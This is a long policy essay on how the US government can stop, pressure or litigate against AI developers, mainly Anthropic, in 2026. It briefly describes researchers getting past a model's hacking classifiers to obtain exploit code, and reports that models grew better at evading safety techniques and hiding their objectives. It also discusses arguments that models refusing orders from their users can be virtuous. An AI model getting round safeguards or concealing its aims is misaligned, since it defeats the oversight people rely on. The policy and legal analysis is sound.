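The United States government can stop a company from offering an AI model much more easily than it can make the company build one. An official can order the company to switch a model off, and anyone with an account can check that it did. Building or retraining a model takes months of skilled work by people who may object to the job, and if they do it badly, outsiders will struggle to tell whether they were unwilling or the work was hard. Officials have several legal tools they can use with developers, most of which are better suited to stopping a model than to getting one built.

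### Buying, and refusing to buy

As a customer, the government can ask for almost anything, including changes to how a model behaves. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, which gave any developer that wanted federal customers a reason to review its training. Agencies can also put terms such as the "all lawful uses" clause into every contract, and they can usually cancel a contract whenever they want. But a developer that dislikes the terms can turn down the sale, and a company that earns most of its money elsewhere can afford to lose the revenue.

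Supply-chain exclusion, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic in March 2026, puts pressure on a developer without requiring it to do anything. The developer can still sell to everyone else, but much of the damage comes through other companies, because a contractor that uses the same software for military and civilian work may find it simpler to drop the product altogether. Exclusion is a self-defeating way to obtain a model, since the government gives up its own use of it.

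### Ordering a company to produce

The Defense Production Act is the closest American law comes to letting the government make a developer work for it. Its main provision lets the president require a company to accept a contract for national defence and put it ahead of other customers' orders, if the company can do the work. In March 2020 Trump used it to make General Motors give priority to ventilators for Covid patients, which the company was already preparing to build. Officials can also use the act to demand information. In October 2023 the Biden administration used it to order developers to report on the training of their largest models and share safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

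In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act for something harder, getting Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Whether that would have worked depends partly on where the restrictions were. If they were only in the contract, the Pentagon could have said it wanted an existing product on different terms. The Commerce Department's regulations under the act let a supplier reject a priority order when the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon could have answered that the policy wasn't fixed, since Anthropic had already relaxed it for government users.

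The same regulations let a supplier decline an order for something it does not supply. If Claude had learned in training to refuse a task, a version that did not refuse would arguably be a new product. The act also makes an exception for contracts of employment, so officials cannot use it to make a particular researcher keep working. A ventilator manufacturer can hire other people, so the exception hardly affects an order for ventilators, but it matters a good deal when only a few hundred people know how to do the work and some of them would rather resign.

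The act is therefore strongest when the government wants more of something a company already makes, such as computing time or copies of an existing model, or wants it sooner. How far the act reaches beyond that is uncertain.

### The export order of 12 June 2026

The government's quickest success against a developer came through export controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable had extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

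Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Senior officials learned of this, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of what happened next. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor.

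*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) added that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Officials may also have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentioned a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

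Anthropic received the order on 12 June in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including those inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

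Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses it to tell a single company, privately and without the usual public consultation, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

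Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

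Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everybody that night. The R Street Institute, a think tank, pointed out that people sign up for AI services with an email address, can disguise their location with commercial software, and can forward the answers to anyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein noted that a ban on staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

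Both sides wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described intense daily talks. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day.

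By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Fable passes a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. It now also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It is unclear how much danger the new classifier removed. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It also wrote that government testers had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is true, the original safeguards were already good, but both statements come from the company. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

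### Is using a model an export?

Whether Lutnick had the authority to issue this order depends on what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considered three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Export law fits weights best because they are the technology itself. But when customers use a model online, its weights stay on the servers of the developer or its cloud providers, so an export control on weights would cover employees who handle them but almost no users.

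Lutnick's order covered access, and the Commerce Department's own past opinions count against it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found the three opinions still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export law. Its supporters would have had little reason to write it if the department already had that power.

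The rules on foreigners inside the United States raise another difficulty. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that, under a 2016 rule, briefly seeing an item or merely having potential access to it is not necessarily a release. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the source code or the design.

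The Commerce Department could reply that a model's answers can give away its technology. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The worry seems reasonable, but the deemed-export rule leaves out finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code with a lot of effort. On that precedent, giving someone access to a model would not count as a release just because they could laboriously copy it.

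A model's answers might themselves count as technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. Working attack code might qualify. Controlling the answers would avoid the problem of release, since the user receives them. But in his letter, Lutnick placed the licence requirement on the two models and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone to build.

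The order's scope also fitted the cited rules poorly. The rule on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered a Canadian lawyer as much as a Russian officer. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's required notice process for emerging technologies and whether the department had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

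There may not have been a standard to apply. Hoefer described two that a government could choose. It could control a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it could control any model with a dangerous capability, however common that capability is. Anthropic's defence assumed the first standard, because it relied on other models being able to do the same. Hoefer thought critics underrated the second, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. But the second standard would also expose nearly every leading model to an order like this one. Officials would find it easier to administer, because they would not need to know what other models around the world can do.

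Even so, Rozenshtein thought the order's legal framework was at least plausible on its face, and better than the supply-chain designation's. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, and Lutnick lifted it a week later. Anthropic had complied within hours, though it called the order disproportionate. A company that faces criminal penalties and has to decide the same evening will usually obey first, so an order can work even if its legal basis is insecure.

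### What the government got

The government took a commercial model off the market in one evening, three days after its release. It then got several things it had not formally ordered. Besides the classifier, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and significant computing power for joint research and testing. Some of this continued work already under way, and Anthropic had its own reasons to want it. But the talks show how officials who can stop a product from being sold can ask for something in return for permission to sell it. The company will often agree to retrain a safeguard or reassign engineers so that it can start selling again.

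But the government did not use the order to acquire the weights, run the model itself or use it for its own purposes. The concessions were all towards stricter safeguards and more testing, which the company could accept. In February the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to loosen its restrictions, and nothing in the June episode shows that an export order could have achieved that.

Blocking a model would be an awkward way to make its developer agree to some military use, because it also deprives everyone else of the model in the meantime, including people the government wants to help. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the loss of the two models as a setback to the cyber capabilities of American allies. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could also shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The government can easily threaten a ban,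 but keeping a leading model off the market for months would harm its own interests.

### Pressure without an order

After 12 June every developer knew that if it refused an official request, an order might follow. OpenAI began its staged release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial reprieve, without Lutnick needing to send it a letter like the one he sent Anthropic. OpenAI called the staged release a "short-term step" while it and the government worked out a repeatable process for later models.

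Officials can also pressure a developer in other ways, because a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on computers needs many kinds of permission. A new data centre may need air-quality permits, a grid connection or the use of federal land. Antitrust agencies can investigate developers' deals with the large cloud companies, and the Federal Trade Commission had already published a report on such deals in January 2025. Companies also need the securities regulator to clear their paperwork before they can sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing weeks before the export order. Each of these agencies has legitimate reasons to be slow or thorough, so a developer may never know whether a delay is a punishment.

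The government's contracts with other firms may give it even more leverage over a developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply developers with computing power and also sell cloud services to the government, so officials can pressure a developer's suppliers without contacting the developer. Officials can also pressure its customers, as Hegseth did with his post about military contractors.

Informal pressure is easy for officials to apply and leaves few documents. But it relies on the company's fear of something worse, and it works best for small requests, such as a delay or a shorter list of customers. A developer that would rather lose money than comply can force officials to either back down or issue a formal order, subject to the limits on their formal powers.

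### Approval before release

A licensing law would replace this bargaining by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The United States does not have one. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

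Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to select those partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but thought it created a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

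Lutnick imposed a licence requirement ten days after the order, despite its disclaimer about licensing, using powers that Congress had granted in the export laws. The order leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact, so the disclaimer was not a promise that there would be no licensing.

The administration continued to prefer agreements to rules. On 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, and announced an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies agreed to voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’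 executive order and industry accord*.

On 3 December the administration's task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the nonbinding accord's main goals (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). After what happened in June, it may be prudent for companies to keep these promises, but the accord itself does not legally require them to.

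Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By early December members had made three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

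The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original in July. In November Trahan released a revision that added the risks of self-improving AI systems, but Obernolte has not formally joined it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

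The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would intervene further in a developer's internal work. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The regulator could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues took this to mean that the regulator could ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

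A rule requiring humans to supervise research comes closer than anything in current law to dictating how a developer builds its models, but it would still limit only what the company does for itself. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three bills would greatly strengthen the government's power to stop or slow a developer, but would do little to help the Pentagon if it wanted a model without restrictions.

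A licensing law could also restrain the government, because officials would have to follow its criteria and procedures when they blocked a model. Anthropic made this case in June, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. But developers have an interest in making such a law undemanding. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market.

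Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They take control in January and seem eager to investigate technology companies, but their majorities are too small to override a veto. A licensing bill will need either Trump's signature or a good number of Republican votes to become law.

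## Can the courts stop a government from punishing a developer that refuses?

In 2026 American courts stopped three of the four punishments that the Trump administration had imposed on Anthropic. A judge in San Francisco suspended the three in March and ruled them unlawful in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the fourth, which keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts.

The rulings bear on the objection that forecasts like Thompson's underrate the force of law. Thompson began with international relations, where nobody can make a powerful state obey a treaty, and applied the same reasoning to a government and a company inside one country. He needs to defend that step. If an international court ordered the United States to stop bombing Iran, nobody would expect the air force to comply. But when a federal judge orders an agency to stop enforcing a ban, the agency's lawyers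 normally tell its staff to stop. Even in Thompson's example of paying taxes under threat of force, a taxpayer can sue the tax authority and win a refund.

Courts can stop a president from punishing a company because the president has to act through other people. Officials cancel the contracts, prosecutors bring the charges, and contractors drop the supplier. Many of them will follow an order only while they think it is lawful, and they rely on judges to decide whether it is. Thompson could accept this for everyday disputes and still expect judges to give way, or officials to ignore their rulings, once a government believes its own power is at stake. Testing his view therefore requires cases in which a president invoked war or national security and a company sued anyway.

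### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to go on strike. President Truman feared that a strike would stop weapons production, and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the government in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president could issue such an order only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gave him the power. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Black also wrote that being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep production going. Truman gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

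This case counts against the view that law gives way in wartime. Truman obeyed the Court even though he believed that soldiers' lives depended on the steel and he had the means to keep the mills.

But *Youngstown* gives AI developers only limited protection. Black ruled against a president who was acting without Congress. In a concurring opinion that judges have since relied on more than Black's, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions of the laws that allowed some seizures, whereas Hegseth could cite two statutes. Truman also took the companies' property, while the Pentagon mostly refused to buy from Anthropic, and no company has a right to sell to the government. *Youngstown* would fit better if, without a statute allowing it, officials seized a model's weights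 or forced a developer to retrain it.

Anthropic still argued in the San Francisco court that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Trump the power to order every federal agency to stop using its products. This was the one legal theory that failed outright, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin wrote that Anthropic had cited a few procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his authority. But she used *Youngstown* to answer the government's objection that a court cannot rule against the president. She wrote that Anthropic wanted an order against the agencies that would carry out his instructions. The companies in the 1952 case had likewise sued Sawyer, not Truman.

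### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth designated it under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code grew out of worries in Congress in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Section 4713 of title 41, which dates from 2018, covers information technology across the government and the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Under both laws, the secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

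A supplier excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to challenge the exclusion, and can do so only in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section, along with the posts by Trump and Hegseth, in the federal trial court in San Francisco. It filed that case and its section 4713 challenge on 9 March. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, described section 4713 as rarely used, so the judges had little precedent.

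### San Francisco

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, four weeks after the posts. It suspended Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and the section 3252 designation. She gave two examples of how far the posts reached. Trump's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and Hegseth's ban would have stopped a company from being a defence contractor if its customer-service chatbot ran on Claude. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

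On 27 August Lin gave her final judgment, ruling for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252, because Congress had aimed that law at covert acts such as hacking and hidden code, and Anthropic had stated its position on the contract openly. The government had also changed its account of the danger. In mid-March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed copies, the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides whether to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

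The Pentagon had also taken shortcuts. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The four-page assessment was dated the first business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The record contains no discussion of less intrusive measures. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo calling Anthropic hostile, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

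Lin also found two breaches of the Constitution. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for criticising the government, so she had to decide whether they would have treated a company that refused quietly the same way. The government said they would have. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work. No official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers. The posts attacked Anthropic's arrogance, rhetoric and ideology.

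The other breach was of the Fifth Amendment, which normally entitles people to a chance to respond before the government takes something from them. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin thought earlier notice would have mattered, because the Pentagon had misunderstood how much access Anthropic had to its deployed models, and the company could easily have corrected the mistake.

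Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but she quoted the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". The Court still ruled for the government in that case, so the line offers limited reassurance. An exchange in Lin's own courtroom better illustrates the danger of abdication. She asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

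Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, welcomed the decision. His *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026) objected both to flimsy claims of security threats and to officials using social media to attack companies. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued the Pentagon's side. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses of it. That uncertainty is a real problem for a commander even if the supplier has no bad motives, but section 3252 requires an adversary, which made the Pentagon's position difficult.

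### Washington

The appeals court took a different view, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness". From then on, civilian agencies could use Claude under Lin's injunction, while the Pentagon could go on removing it from its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

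The three judges heard the case on 19 May. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by Trump, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said of Claude, as Bloomberg reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," she said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

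On 25 September Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that section 4713 covers, citing three facts. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to block actions the company wants to prevent. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

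This argument is better than Michael's first one because it doesn't depend on Anthropic tampering with a model after delivery. Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a written statement of the values and priorities the company wants the model to have. A model trained this way could refuse an order on a classified network that its developer cannot reach. Reuters reported that Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. He treated balancing such risks as Hegseth's job.

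The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. On free speech, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. On fair process, he found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to contest it. Section 4713 normally requires advance notice but lets an agency delay it when an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action.

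Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse entry, she argued that Anthropic fell within the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The entry probably omits a "not", because that argument would mean she agreed with the majority on the main question, and it is hard to reconcile with what she said in May.

Critics of the decision focused on how broadly the majority had read the law. In section 4713, the words "otherwise manipulate" end a list that begins with sabotage and malice. Read with the rest of the list, they suggest hidden tampering, but on their own they might cover a developer that openly trains its model to refuse certain requests. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the court had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words gave a different picture of the threats it had in mind.

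The broad reading matters to other developers because every leading company trains its models to refuse some things. If built-in refusals and a contract dispute are enough for a designation, the Pentagon could probably have designated any of OpenAI's models too, had OpenAI held out. The CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The CCIA had supported Anthropic in the case, so it was not neutral, but it represents many companies that compete with one another.

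### Where the rulings conflict

Both courts could be right about their own statute, because someone who is not an adversary can still be "any person". But the judges also disagreed about the facts and about what the Constitution requires.

Katsas described a dispute over an overseas operation. In what seems to be the same episode, Lin found only the executive's remark that Michael had cited, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the use. The government's lawyers in San Francisco also emphasized refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. According to Lin, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Katsas saw such events as reasons to doubt a product the military might depend on, while Lin looked for signs of sabotage and found none.

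They also disagreed about why the government had acted. One of Lin's arguments is weak. She inferred that Anthropic would have been designated even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, because the government had said it worried about the company secretly altering its models whatever the contract said. But Hegseth's ultimatum had made designation a penalty for not agreeing, which strongly suggests that agreeing would have prevented it. Katsas's explanation fits the ultimatum better.

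The refusal doesn't explain the rest of what the government did. A refused contract term might be a reason to keep Claude out of military systems, but it is hardly a reason to stop an arts agency from using it or a contractor from having it answer customers' emails. Katsas and Rao were reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin was also reviewing the two posts. The refusal may have led to the exclusion, and Anthropic's public criticism may have led officials to go much further. This would mostly reconcile the two rulings, but not completely, because Lin found that the narrower section 3252 designation was retaliation too.

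The Washington court's position on notice was not obviously consistent with its own recent decisions. In August it had ruled for Hesai, holding that the Pentagon should have shown the company its unclassified evidence and let it reply before publicly listing it as a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that ruling and saw no reason to treat Anthropic worse. The Pentagon's best answer is that section 4713 expressly allows it to give notice late in an emergency. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for six months, which makes it harder to see why it couldn't have waited a few days for a reply.

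Joe Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed the two judges who ruled for his administration, which some readers may take as a sign that law had little to do with the rulings. Henderson doesn't fit that pattern, because George H. W. Bush appointed her.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases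 are a small basis for a forecast, but they suggest the September ruling may not be final.

### What the law protected

People who expect the state to prevail can fairly say that the Pentagon punished a supplier for refusing its terms and has so far got away with it. The exclusion took effect before Anthropic could answer and has stayed in force throughout the lawsuit. If Anthropic eventually wins, it will gain the right to compete for business that the Pentagon has spent months moving to Anthropic's rivals. The April order is also close to what Thompson would predict, because the judges were least willing to intervene when the government said a war depended on the outcome.

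But he had predicted that the government would destroy Anthropic or remove its chief executive, and the courts mattered more to that outcome. The exclusion that survived covers only the Pentagon's own supply chain, whereas the ban across the whole government and Hegseth's attempt to make every military contractor boycott Anthropic could have crippled the company. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose half or more of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Lin suspended the bans within a month. The government appealed, and in August it cited Anthropic's continuing federal contracts as an argument in court. It also pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force by then. But the section 4713 exclusion was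 in force too, so the growth suggests that the company could withstand that exclusion.

The government's restraint is weaker evidence than Truman's, because it gave up less. Its lawyers never found a statute to support Hegseth's boycott and stopped defending it, and the Pentagon kept the power it most wanted, to remove Claude from its own systems. Nobody knows how any administration would respond if a court ordered it to give up control of an AI system it believed it needed to win a war. Congress could also remove much of the courts' role by passing a law that gave the president clearer powers. *Youngstown* would then help the government, because the president would be acting with Congress's authorization.

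Even a complete victory in court would not have given Anthropic a veto over what the Pentagon does with AI. Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, and Lin's orders never required it to keep Claude or to honour the two restrictions. If the Pentagon had agreed to the restrictions in a contract and then broken them, Anthropic could have sued. But a company that sues the federal government for breach of contract can usually get only money, not an order to stop the breach.

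Courts can therefore limit how the government punishes a developer for refusing, but they don't decide whether the refused use goes ahead. If the pending petition fails and the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can bar a developer that rejects its terms from all Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, and give its reasons afterwards. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can still stop buying Claude immediately. But to keep Claude out of other companies' defence work, it would have to use the ordinary rules for excluding contractors, which give a company a chance to defend itself.

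## What power do developers keep?

Forecasts of state control leave developers little choice. Thompson expects a developer to submit or face destruction, and Aschenbrenner expects it to agree to a merger because it cannot protect its models alone. The main objection to both forecasts is that they underestimate how much companies' own choices matter. Even if the state would win most open confrontations, most decisions about AI never lead to one. By the time a government objects to something, the developer has usually decided how the model behaves and who may use it, and it employs the people who know how to change the model.

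Some writers go further and expect private companies to become more powerful than the state. That claim needs different evidence, because a company can shape a technology without being able to defy a government over it.

### Writing the model's values

A developer's longest-lasting influence comes from training. When Anthropic trains Claude to follow its constitution, it rewards behaviour that fits the document, and this shapes every copy of the model. A trained refusal can take effect whenever someone makes the request, while a contract term matters only if somebody notices a breach and acts on it.

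The question in the title of Patel's essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* is whom a model should defer to when its user, its developer, the law and its own sense of right and wrong disagree. He expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce in the armed forces, government and business within 20 years. Whoever writes the models' constitutions would then set the character of nearly every soldier and official. He suspects that companies say little about this because they would rather not advertise that they control these documents.

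The argument holds even without so extreme a forecast. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency once collected every phone record in America under a law about records "relevant" to an investigation, on the theory that some of them might prove useful later. A secret court approved the programme for years. An "all lawful uses" clause would have permitted it for as long as that reading of the law stood, but a model that had learned to refuse bulk collection might still have refused.

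Patel thinks refusals like this can prevent disasters. He cites the East German border guards who would not shoot in 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who broke protocol by not reporting a warning of American missiles that he correctly judged to be false. He concedes that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". A commander has good reason to worry about a model that might disobey, and Judge Katsas treated the restrictions built into Claude as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude it. Training is the hardest form of control for a customer to remove, but it also gave the Pentagon its best legal argument for excluding Anthropic.

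A constitution gives the developer that wrote it power only to the extent that training makes the model follow it, and developers cannot rely on that completely. Nolan reported in *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity* (2026) that Anthropic had told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well it had aligned them.

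### Access and expertise

Developers also decide what to release, to whom and on what conditions, usually without asking anyone. When Anthropic released Fable, it began keeping all usage data for 30 days, even for business customers whose plans had promised to keep none. The company said it needed the data to catch jailbreaks. Whether or not that was the whole reason, Anthropic changed the privacy terms for many other companies with one announcement.

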